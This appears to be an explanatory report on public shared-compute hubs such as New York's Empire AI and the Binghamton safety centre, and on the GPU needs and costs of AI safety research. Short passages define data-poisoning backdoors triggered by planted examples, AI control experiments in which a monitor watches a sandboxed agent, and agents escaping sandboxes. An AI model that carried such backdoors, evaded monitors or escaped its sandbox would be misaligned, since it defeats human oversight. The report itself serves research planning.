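# University AI Security Centres and State Hubs That Share Computing for Safety Research

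## Shared computing and the safety research that uses it

American states, universities and federal agencies have begun to fund large computers that many research institutions share. A shared compute hub is a facility that several institutions use under common rules, regardless of who owns it. Most public hubs serve all of science, and many of their users work on medicine or the climate rather than on artificial intelligence (AI) itself.

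A smaller part of this computing goes to safety research, or will if current plans hold. Safety research examines whether AI systems behave as intended, resist attack and stay under human direction. The clearest case is New York, where a safety centre at Binghamton University plans to use Empire AI, the state's shared computers. How much such an arrangement helps depends on the computing that safety researchers need, which varies considerably with the kind of work.

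### Computers and models

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, adapt, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. GPUs differ widely in price and memory, and memory matters because a model normally has to fit into it to run. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of what university researchers can train on their own equipment, listed prices for three common types. The RTX 3090, a desktop card, cost $1,300 and had 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The A6000, for workstations, cost $4,800 and had 48 GB, and the A100, for data centres, cost $19,000 and had 80 GB.

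Hubs usually grant computing time in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). Pythia-1B, a small language model, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, or 4,608 GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues timed single training steps under many software settings and extrapolated from them. They estimated that four A100s with the best settings would do the same job in 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Four of the newer H100s would need 8 days, and four RTX 3090s would need 77. A grant of 1,000 GPU-hours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which chip it is for.

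A cluster is a set of GPUs on a network fast enough for one job to use several of them at once. The GPUs sit in servers called nodes. Empire AI's first machine, Alpha, has 13 nodes with eight 80 GB H100 GPUs each, or 104 GPUs in all, according to *Empire AI*, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's guide for its users. Each node has eight 400-gigabit-per-second connections to a specialised high-speed network. A university can own many GPUs and still have no cluster in this sense. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024 and found that 41% had no way to run a job across several nodes of their institution's machines.

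A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples. Running the model, which researchers call inference, means using the parameters to compute an output from an input. The intermediate numbers in this computation are the model's activations.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines because the parameters are public. Others keep the parameters private and offer API access, where the user sends an input over the network to the company's computers and gets the output back. Companies can also grant intermediate kinds of access. API access limits research because researchers cannot access the model directly, as Gil and Jha (2024) point out in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*,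 and adding GPUs at a hub does not remove this limit.

### Four kinds of safety research and what they need

*AI Forge*, a guide for university teams by DARPA, the US military's research agency, defines three kinds of safety research: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA treats evaluation as part of all three, but it is common enough on its own to be covered separately. DARPA does not state how much computing this research takes, so the needs have to be inferred from the methods.

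Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. The tester sets the model many tasks and repeats them, so evaluation mainly requires a large number of model runs. Rare failures take more runs to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. API access is enough for much of this work, as long as the company permits it and the tester can pay.

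Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher records the activations while the model handles an input, then changes some of them and runs the model again to find out which ones caused the output. This requires access to the activations, which usually means having the weights on a machine the researcher controls. DARPA uses the word "interpretability" more broadly, to include attempts to explain failures without access to the internals.

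Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone tries to make it fail. Some attacks work through the input, and testing for those takes many runs because a real attacker would keep trying. Others work through the training data. An attacker adds a few bad examples, and the trained model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain trigger. To study this, a researcher plants the examples, fine-tunes the model and tests it, then repeats all three steps with a different number of bad examples or a different defence.

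AI control is research on keeping AI systems within set bounds even if they are not trustworthy. In a typical experiment, an agent (a model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code) works inside a sandbox, a closed software environment, while a second model, the monitor, watches for forbidden actions. Such experiments need many long runs, and each run uses two models instead of one. They can also need fine-tuning, since researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave to test whether the monitor catches it. DARPA's definition is again wider and covers any technique for building systems "that reliably execute human intent".

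A university can do all of this without training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date). Much of it resembles what academics with GPUs already do. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70–80% of respondents used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% trained models from scratch, and those had fewer than a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth and social media, and their survey was small and covered AI research in general, so it is at best a rough guide to safety researchers. But the workshop participants whose views Gil and Jha collected also listed probing, analysing and fine-tuning existing models among the work that immediately needs large-scale resources.

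### A worked example: 70 billion parameters

Running a model differs most clearly from retraining it in how much memory it needs. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, has 140 GB of weights, so running it requires two 80 GB GPUs. The remaining 20 GB must hold the activations and anything else the run requires.

Full fine-tuning, in which training may change every parameter, takes about eight times as much memory. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted what the GPUs have to hold for each parameter. This includes the parameter itself, its gradient, which indicates how the parameter should change, and the data of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and running averages of the gradient (the momentum) and its square (the variance).

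| What the GPUs hold | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Fourteen GPUs with 80 GB each hold exactly 1,120 GB, which leaves no working memory. The activations alone can take up a lot of memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, with 32 texts of about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch. Recomputing most activations instead of storing them cut this to about 8 GB but required a third more computation. Data-centre GPUs often come eight to a node, so a researcher would probably ask for two full nodes. Those 16 GPUs hold 1,280 GB, which leaves 160 GB of working memory.

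The count also assumes that the GPUs split the numbers between them. The simplest way to train on several GPUs puts a full copy of everything on each one, but here no GPU could hold a full copy. GPUs that split the numbers have to keep fetching them from each other, so the network matters as much as the number of chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that a full split adds 50% to the traffic between GPUs.

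The 16-byte rule is a convention for one common set-up, and other optimisers and number formats give different totals. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. Researchers can also use far less memory by freezing most of the parameters and training only a few, if that suits the experiment, because frozen parameters need no gradients or optimiser data.

Academic researchers typically had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Eight 80 GB GPUs can run the 70-billion-parameter model comfortably, so much evaluation and interpretability work is possible without a hub. They cannot fully fine-tune it, because full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per parameter and their 640 GB of memory would hold only 40 billion parameters. Even a hub can be too small for larger models. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 of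 these GPUs to hold its weights and 200 for full fine-tuning, nearly twice as many as Alpha had.

### Centres, hubs and programmes

Announcements about public AI research often fail to distinguish between safety centres, shared compute hubs and funding programmes, which differ in cost and purpose. A safety centre is a research organisation whose staff study the safety or security of AI, and it may not own a large computer. A shared compute hub provides computers for researchers to use. A funding programme gives particular projects money or credits for computing time for a limited period.

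The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is a safety centre. Binghamton University says in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* that the centre is not a data centre. Empire AI is a hub that New York's research institutions, the state and private donors set up to build "shared AI computing infrastructure for academic research", as described in Empire AI's *Who We Are*. AI Forge is a federal funding programme. Through it, DARPA and its partner agencies plan to fund university-led projects of up to a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

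Press coverage and official names often blur these distinctions. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes the Binghamton centre as a state-run testing programme. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* places the centre's 80 researchers at Binghamton, but *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, says they stay at their home institutions around the state. The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) $100 million "State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs program" is a funding programme for hubs.

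Tom Secunda, who chairs Empire AI and led the donors to the Binghamton centre, made a similar distinction at a ceremony in Buffalo, calling compute "the tool" and naming researchers and data as separate needs (WXXI News, *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus*, 2026). A state that buys compute does not necessarily get safety research. Alpha supported more than 130 projects, and the fields Empire AI highlights are health, neuroscience, climate science and advanced manufacturing. A centre without its own machines depends on another organisation's rules for computing time. DARPA intends AI Forge to give university teams both money and access to large-scale compute and models.

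### Two meanings of "AI security"

In the narrow sense, AI security means preventing attacks that steal a model, corrupt its training data or trick it into misbehaving. DARPA uses the word roughly this way when it presents adversarial robustness as the means of building "secure AI".

Others use "security" to cover nearly all of safety research. Binghamton University has a single research area called "Safety and Security", which covers both whether AI systems behave as intended and whether people misuse them. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the centre's two interim directors, told CBS News that its problems include how to prevent agents from escaping their sandboxes. This work belongs to AI control because the danger comes from the AI system rather than an outside attacker, but DARPA calls it "secure sandboxing".

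From here on, "security" means protection from attack, and "safety research" means the whole field, including security. A university "AI security centre" whose staff also work on evaluation or interpretability therefore counts as a safety centre. "National security", the declared purpose of AI Forge, is separate and refers to the military and intelligence uses an AI system might serve.

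## Why states and universities pay for shared computing

The case for spending public money on shared compute, so far as it concerns safety research, has four premises:

1. Companies supply too little independent safety research.
2. University researchers could do more of it but lack compute.
3. Sharing machines costs less than buying them separately.
4. A state or a university is a proper payer.

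The safety case for a hub depends on all four premises. If one fails, a hub that also serves medicine or climate science may still be worth its cost.

### What companies study and what they leave out

Companies publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. It used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers by title and abstract, and classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability, a category that includes bias and other harms from products already in use. The universities published 795 of these papers and the companies 383, but safety made up about 15% of the companies' smaller total output, against about 12% at the universities. Anthropic,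 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

Companies also have the models, engineers and compute, so it is not obvious that public money achieves more at a university.

Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies' choice of topics follows their commercial interests, and that the people best placed to notice harm from a product have reasons to play it down. Company papers increasingly concentrate on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release, while research on bias now comes only from academics. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses or legal liability. Moving research from companies to universities would therefore not by itself fill these gaps.

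Kraprayoon (2025) makes the economic argument in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits. But they have less reason to pay for basic research on models' unexpected abilities, which brings little immediate revenue; protection against attacks by foreign states, which takes years; or the study of failures that arise when many agents interact, where liability is unclear. The memo is advocacy and does not measure the shortfall, but its reasoning is ordinary economics, since a company that pays for knowledge everyone can use gets only part of the benefit.

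A simpler reason to want outside research is that a company's tests of its own model, however extensive or good, may not serve as a check on the company. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on frontier-model developers, quotes the state's expert working group on this point. The working group recalled that the tobacco industry had concealed what it knew about lung cancer, and it valued outside assessors because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developers.

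Outside researchers still need things that only the companies have. Strauss and colleagues list records of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and the results of internal evaluations. Academic partnerships with companies often require the company's approval before publication. More GPUs would not change any of this. So the premise holds best in a narrow form: independent checking is in short supply, but partly because researchers lack access to what the companies hold.

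### How much compute academics have

The figure most often cited for university compute is more than two years old. It comes from the survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran for three weeks in April 2024. The 50 respondents worked at 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% were PhD students. The questions covered what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned.

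The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped ones had four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Cloud computing (renting computers over the internet from companies such as Amazon) hardly helped, because 85% had no budget for it. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another found the waits much longer near deadlines. Computing resources differed greatly between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs in one machine, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

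These numbers are from spring 2024. Only 10% of respondents could use an H100, then the newest data-centre GPU, and New York agreed to fund Empire AI in the same month as the survey. The numbers are better evidence of why states began to pay for shared computing than of what researchers lack today.

Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, brought the picture up to date in November 2026, in an article for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that represents computing researchers. For GPUs per researcher they still use the 2024 survey. Their other figures concern the distance from industry and the spread of national resources:

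- The compute used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of such models, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.
- ACCESS, the NSF programme that gives researchers time on national computers, has served more than 2,000 institutions. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.
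- Researchers at R1 universities, the top tier for research activity, made up about 71% of users of the national resources from 2014 to 2023 and had roughly three-quarters of the computing time.
- The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026, NSF gave $35 million for a centre that is to work out how a permanent NAIRR will run.

Grants that a group could use to buy its own machines have also become harder to get. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year and that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. They also report that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at R1 universities in states that have historically received little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million at R1 universities elsewhere. So although free national computing exists, the shortage is worst at institutions that have trouble competing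 for it.

Participants in the 2024 NSF workshop thought the shortage changes what people study. According to Gil and Jha's summary of their views, academics steer their research towards what their machines can do. Many also hold a second post at a company for a day a week or more, partly to use its computers, data and models, and are often not allowed to publish what they do there. If that is typical, a lack of university compute reduces the independence of research as well as its quantity. These were impressions, not measurements, from people who wanted more resources. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that computing resources correlate with citations, but a 2026 paper is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*.

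### Staff, permission and models

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still argue that GPUs are the wrong thing to buy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies unequal compute as a main driver of the divide in AI research and development, but says that efforts to widen access will probably do little to close it. Universities can do safety research without training frontier models, so this matters less here. The stronger objection is that other resources run out before GPUs do.

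One reason to share computing is that skilled staff are scarce. Many research groups run their own clusters and leave the maintenance to graduate students. Gil and Jha describe students who replace failing machines and upgrade software libraries, which takes time from research and teaches them little of use. National computers would spare them this work, but moving an experiment there takes a lot of learning, and many AI researchers do not know what is available. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) adds that academic software often stops working once the people who wrote it leave or the maintenance money runs out. It proposes hiring research software engineers to help scientists improve their code. Allen and Taufer also see time as scarce, because faculty with heavy teaching loads must write the proposals that win computing and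 money.

Permission can also be scarce. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI, using their public pages as of 19 September 2026. Nine listed at least one eligibility condition, but six did not give the award's duration and seven reported nothing about use or results. The terms of eight or nine programmes, depending on which of two model-assisted readings one follows, did not establish that a winner could start work without further action by the university.

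Lavinda then followed one award, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team that Lavinda led. The university required a review even of free AI tools. Lavinda submitted a request limited to public or unrestricted information, received an automatic ticket, and still had no decision 18 days later. This is a single case reported by the person waiting, and 18 days is not long for a university. Also, only one of the ten programmes, the NAIRR Pilot, allocated compute directly, while most of the others gave credits or seats. But the case shows how an award can count as access before anyone can use it.

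One argument for hubs is that they can employ one group of specialists for all their users, while separate clusters would each need their own or make do with students. California's legislators seem to have recognised this, because their bill required CalCompute, the state's planned public cluster, to include people to operate the machines and to train and support users, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

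A hub helps less with permission, and it does not help with access to private models. It suits groups that already have people with the right skills and can answer their research questions with open-weight models, because compute may well be what limits them.

### The arithmetic of a shared pool

Groups that do need GPUs could buy their own, so the case for a hub also depends on sharing being cheaper. New York made this claim for Empire AI in *Governor Hochul Announces Steps to Advance Artificial Intelligence Capablity at SUNY* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2024), which promised "efficiencies of scale" that no single university could achieve. Sharing saves money mainly because groups do not all need their machines at once.

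Suppose 20 research groups each need 32 GPUs a tenth of the time. If every group buys its own, they own 640 GPUs, and on average 576 of them stand idle. If they share, an average of two groups need GPUs at any moment, which takes 64. Demand varies, so the pool has to be larger than that. How much larger depends on the number of groups that want GPUs at the same time, X. If their needs are independent, X has a binomial distribution:

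P(X = k) = C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k groups out of 20. The probabilities for zero to five groups are 0.122, 0.270, 0.285, 0.190, 0.090 and 0.032, so a pool of 160 GPUs, enough for five groups, meets all demand about 98.9% of the time with a quarter of the hardware. Shortages are more likely when a given group needs its 32 GPUs, because there is a 3.5% chance that at least five of the other 19 groups need theirs too.

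The case for sharing is weaker when research groups need computing at the same time. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed submission dates, and Gil and Jha describe groups that run experiments continuously to meet one deadline after another. Researchers therefore see shared queues as unreliable when they need them most, and many prefer to own their machines.

Suppose busy weeks before deadlines make up a tenth of the year. Each group needs its GPUs with a probability of 55% in those weeks and 5% in the rest. These values are only an illustration, but they keep the average at 10%, as before. The table gives the share of time in which a pool meets all demand.

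| GPUs in the pool | Independent needs | With deadlines, whole year | With deadlines, busy weeks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 0.6% |
| 320 | over 99.9% | 94.1% | 40.9% |
| 448 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 640 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pool of 160 GPUs still looks tolerable over the whole year, but in the busy weeks an average of 11 groups want GPUs and only five can have them. Restoring the original reliability takes 448 GPUs, which cuts the hardware saving from 75% to 30%. If all 20 groups needed their GPUs in exactly the same weeks, pooling would save nothing.

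A hub can ease the problem in two ways. First, it can set priorities. Gil and Jha report that some groups that pool their machines already take turns according to whose conference comes next. Second, it can serve researchers in other computational sciences, who mostly submit to journals, which have no deadlines, so their demand should be steadier. Before a deadline, a hub for all of science might therefore serve AI safety researchers better than an AI-only hub of the same size, if its rules let urgent jobs go ahead of work that can wait.

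Sharing has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out, such as the time spent applying for access and adapting software. Gil and Jha point out that much academic AI research consists of small or medium-sized student projects. For a project that needs two GPUs for a weekend, the time spent on paperwork could easily be worth more than the computing.

### Owning and renting

Renting is another way to avoid idle machines. Khandelwal and colleagues compared renting with owning in 2024 for a machine with eight 80 GB A100s. Owning it cost less than $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. At those prices, owning is cheaper than renting by the hour if the machine is busy more than about 31% of the time, assuming Amazon would charge the reserved rate for single hours. Cloud companies normally charge more for short rentals, which would favour owning. But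 the itemised prices for owned machines cover only hardware, and including electricity, buildings and staff would favour renting.

Each of the 20 groups uses its GPUs 10% of the time, so a group working alone should rent. If the groups share, they should buy, because their pool of 160 GPUs is busy about 40% of the time. This is a strong argument for pooling, and the table shows it in dollars, at $200,000 per machine.

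| How the 20 groups get GPUs | GPUs | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each group buys its own | 640 | $16.0 million |
| They buy a pool for independent needs | 160 | $4.0 million |
| They buy a pool large enough for deadlines | 448 | $11.2 million |
| They rent only the hours they use | 64 on average | $5.2 million |

Deadlines reverse the result, because a pool large enough to meet them sits mostly idle for the rest of the year and so costs more than twice as much as renting. The groups would do better to own 64 GPUs and rent more when needed, which would cover every peak for about $4.2 million.

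*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation. It calls public cloud services "prohibitively expensive" for leading research but attractive for short periods of heavy use. The example's dollar figures are from 2024, and a change in either price would move the break-even point. A hub also needs a fast network for jobs that use 32 GPUs, which adds to its cost. The example supports building a shared pool for steady demand, but not a hub sized for the busiest week of the year.

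### What the states say they are buying

Groups that share computing could in principle pay for it themselves. New York and California gave several reasons for using state money instead, and safety was only one of them.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed Empire AI in January 2024. According to Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024), its purposes were to promote responsible research, create jobs and find uses of AI that benefit the public. After the legislature agreed, the governor's office explained its reasons more fully in a release carried by EIN Presswire, *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*, and repeated many of them in May. In California, the main document is the July 2025 committee analysis of SB 53, a bill that would set up a consortium to design CalCompute, which could start work only once the legislature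 provided money.

| Motive | New York, April and May 2024 | California, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unequal access has "enormous implications for AI safety" | Research to "inform and protect the public" |
| Wider access | Researchers, public-interest groups and small companies fall behind | Academics cannot work at the scale of large developers |
| Jobs and growth | Startups, new jobs, a stronger state economy | Startups, workforce development, continued state leadership in AI |
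| Faculty | Attract leading academics | Not among the reasons for CalCompute |
| Rivalry | New York should "win the race"; national security | No foreign rival mentioned |

Both states linked safety to computing access. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that academic institutions usually study whether new technologies are safe and effective, and that they cannot do so for AI without enough compute. New York made a similar argument but did not specify in its releases which safety research the machines would make possible. Greg Morrisett, now one of the Binghamton centre's interim directors, was more specific in the April release, saying that academics had been leaving some research to industry, which does not necessarily share their incentives on fairness, accountability and transparency.

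Others want public compute mainly to limit the power of large companies. Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, made this case in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply of compute, and that a public alternative would do for AI what the postal service and public investment in broadband did for other markets. She wanted entrepreneurs to have access as well as researchers. Her argument about competition does not depend on anyone using the machines for safety research.

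Universities contribute to keep and attract faculty. Under the January proposal, Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer would each pay $25 million and the state would pay $275 million (StateScoop, *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*). Tom Secunda, one of the donors, expected the computers to help recruit talent from around the world. Gil and Jha report that universities let professors spend time in industry partly to avoid losing them.

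Neither the May release nor the committee's reasons for CalCompute mention rivalry with China, a common theme in American debates about AI. Hochul said in April that "whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history," and she wanted New York to win. Her remark could apply to competition with California as much as with China.

A New York taxpayer might object that safety findings benefit everyone, so the federal government should pay for the machines. Kraprayoon does address the memo's proposals to federal agencies. But states have two reasons to pay. First, jobs, companies and professors stay closer to home than published results do, which may be why the announcements feature them so heavily. Second, states have begun to make rules for AI developers. SB 53 would require the largest developers to publish safety protocols, and the California committee compared it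 with the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had just passed. A state that requires such documents needs people who can judge them and who do not work for the developers. These reasons don't show that states are better placed to pay than the federal government, but they are enough for a state to act when federal money is uncertain.

### Faster progress on capabilities

The same GPUs that run safety evaluations can also train more capable models, and some hubs invite such use. In the statement that accompanied SB 53, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, described CalCompute as a source of what startups and researchers need "to develop large-scale AI systems". New York hoped that Empire AI would help universities produce AI companies. People who think that capabilities already advance faster than safety research therefore have reason to hesitate before funding shared computing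 that supports both.

Supporters can point out that industry produced nearly all the notable models of 2024, so a university hub is unlikely to advance the frontier much. Independent safety research starts from a far smaller base, so the same number of GPU-hours could make a larger difference there. Some projects advance both safety and capabilities, since better methods for fine-tuning or understanding a model also help people improve it, but the same is true of safety research inside companies.

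This reply works only if safety researchers get time on the machines. New York did not promise them a fixed share in its 2024 releases. SB 53, as it stood in July 2025, also included no such promise and left the consortium to recommend how CalCompute should choose its users and projects.

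## New York: Empire AI and the Binghamton safety centre

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI, a state-funded shared computing project, in January 2024 and announced the Binghamton safety centre in January 2026. The two have separate budgets and different tasks but share some leaders.

### From a proposal to a working machine

The legislature put Empire AI into the state budget in spring 2024. On 1 May, Hochul announced $275 million of state money for a computing centre at the University at Buffalo, according to *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024). The centre would take years to build, so the consortium started on donated equipment. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, provided its first machine, Alpha, and expert staff. Research could begin in autumn 2024, six months after the budget, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches First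 Phase of Empire AI* (2024).

The budget of May 2025 added $90 million for more computing power and new members. Soon afterwards, Empire AI announced a second machine, the $40 million Beta. Hochul declared it fully online on 5 August 2026, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). When Empire AI announced Beta, it expected to finish its permanent centre in Buffalo, called Gamma, in 2026, but the completion date is now the end of 2027.

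### Members and board

Empire AI is a New York non-profit corporation with its own bylaws, so the state can govern it jointly with public and private universities. In October 2024, the Office of Governor Hochul listed board seats for the state and for six of the seven founding members: Columbia, Cornell, New York University (NYU), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York (CUNY). The seventh founder is the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's research institute. Tom Secunda, a donor to Empire AI and a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, chairs the board.

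Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester joined in 2025, bringing the number of members to ten. SUNY, a system of 64 campuses, counts as one member. The state's 2025 funding expanded access at SUNY's Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook campuses. The governor's office calls Binghamton a founding member because it belongs to SUNY.

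### How $400 million became $500 million

Official totals for Empire AI have grown from $400 million to more than $500 million, and most of the increase came from the 2025 budget. The governor's office itemised the original $400 million in October 2024. Some early coverage confused the total with the state's share. Route Fifty reported in January 2024 that New York would invest $400 million, while StateScoop correctly gave the state's share as $275 million.

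| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| State capital grant, 2024 budget | $250 million |
| SUNY, over ten years | $25 million |
| Founding institutions and private partners | more than $125 million |
| **First total** | **more than $400 million** |
| State, 2025 budget | $90 million |
| **Sum of these items** | **more than $490 million** |
| **Total announced in August 2026** | **more than $500 million** |

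If the universities paid what Hochul proposed, they and the Simons Foundation account for the $125 million. The four private universities were to give $100 million between them, and the foundation committed another $25 million for CUNY's part, according to SUNY (2024). Secunda's contribution would be extra. The three members who joined in 2025 may have supplied the last $10 million or so, but the governor's office has not itemised the newer total.

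ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper that covered the Binghamton centre's launch, reported about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private investment. The public figure equals the sum of the two state budget items, $250 million and $90 million, so SUNY's $25 million seems to be counted as private, although SUNY is a public university system. Counting it as public raises the public share from 68% to 73%.

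### What "11 times" measures

The announcements describe Beta as 11 times more powerful than Alpha, but that figure applies only to training AI models. The figures for inference and storage are different.

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| In use | From autumn 2024 | Fully online August 2026 |
| GPUs | 104 H100s | 288 Blackwells, a newer type |
| Training capacity | 1 | 11 |
| Inference capacity | 1 | 40 |
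| Data storage | 1 | 8 |
| Projects | More than 130 supported | More than 300 in the queue |

Beta also has 60 nodes with ordinary processors, for data processing and for scientific computing that does not need GPUs.

Beta has only 2.8 times as many GPUs as Alpha, so to provide 11 times the training capacity, each new GPU has to be about four times as fast as an old one (11 × 104 ÷ 288 ≈ 4.0). For inference, each has to be about 14 times as fast. Some of this speedup may come from storing numbers in fewer bits, which makes a model run faster but can reduce its accuracy. Blackwell chips have hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which H100s lack. Neither Empire AI nor the governor's office named the model, number format or benchmark behind the multiples, so they are best read as rough upper estimates.

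A researcher who moves from eight GPUs on Alpha to eight on Beta should therefore expect training to run perhaps four times faster, not 11 times. Evaluation and AI control experiments are mostly inference, so they could gain more, provided the results still hold when the model runs at lower numerical precision. Someone who studies a model's activations at their original precision would probably gain less.

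Beta's larger size also makes some new experiments possible, such as full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model, which was too large for Alpha. That takes about 16,000 GB of memory. Beta would have 23,040 GB if each of its GPUs held only as much as one of Alpha's, and they hold more. But the job would take up a large part of a machine that hundreds of projects share.

Beta can supply about 2.5 million GPU-hours a year if it runs without a break. Divided equally among 300 projects, that is about 8,400 GPU-hours each, slightly less than one GPU running all year. The same division for Alpha's 130 projects gives about 7,000. These averages are only a rough guide, because projects do not all run at once or need equal amounts. But they suggest that the number of projects has grown nearly as fast as the number of GPUs, and that most of the gain for an average project comes from faster chips.

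### What researchers do with the machines

Empire AI is a hub for all of science. In October 2024, the governor's office said that work on Alpha would focus on climate change, health disparities, drug discovery, education, food insecurity and urban poverty. A longer list of problems added energy, cybersecurity and medical diagnostics. AI safety was on neither list, though the governor's office cited it in the same release as a reason for public computing. StateScoop's list of subjects, taken from Empire AI's website, is much the same.

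Individual projects show a similar pattern. The first four in the table come from *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026* (Keshav, 2026), by Kiran Keshav, who directs research computing at the consortium. The others come from *BU to establish ‘Institute for AI and Society’*, an article in Binghamton's student newspaper, Pipe Dream, about AI research at the university and the start of Alpha. It is unclear from the article whether all four of its projects use Alpha.

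| Project | Institution | Field | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving users more control over the outputs of language models | Cornell | AI | Yes |
| Proteins linked to brain and muscle disorders | Binghamton | Medicine | No |
| How proteins move and change shape | Buffalo | Medicine | No |
| New materials for flow batteries | NYU | Energy | No |
| Detecting antisemitism on social media | Binghamton | Online harm | No |
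| AI models for studying metal-organic frameworks (porous materials) | Binghamton | Climate | No |
| Protecting power systems from cyberattacks | Binghamton | Security | No |
| A robotic guide dog | Binghamton | Robotics | No |

Only the Cornell project, led by Kilian Weinberger, clearly counts as safety research, because it aims to make the models themselves safer and more reliable. The work on antisemitism examines language models and social media, but its purpose is to find hateful content. The security project protects the electricity grid, not an AI system. All eight could fit the state's phrase "responsible AI", which covers beneficial uses of AI as well as research on whether it is safe. Taking the phrase to mean only safety research would greatly overstate how much of that research Empire AI supports.

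Eight of the more than 130 projects on Alpha were picked for publicity, so they can't show what share dealt with safety. When Alpha started, Cornell's Greg Morrisett and Columbia's Jeannette Wing both connected it with research on AI itself. Morrisett mentioned the limits of the technology, and Wing mentioned new AI techniques alongside neuroscience, earth science and misinformation. The Binghamton centre, which they now lead, is the state's first large commitment to researchers who will use Empire AI mainly for safety.

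### A gift, a promise and a temporary building

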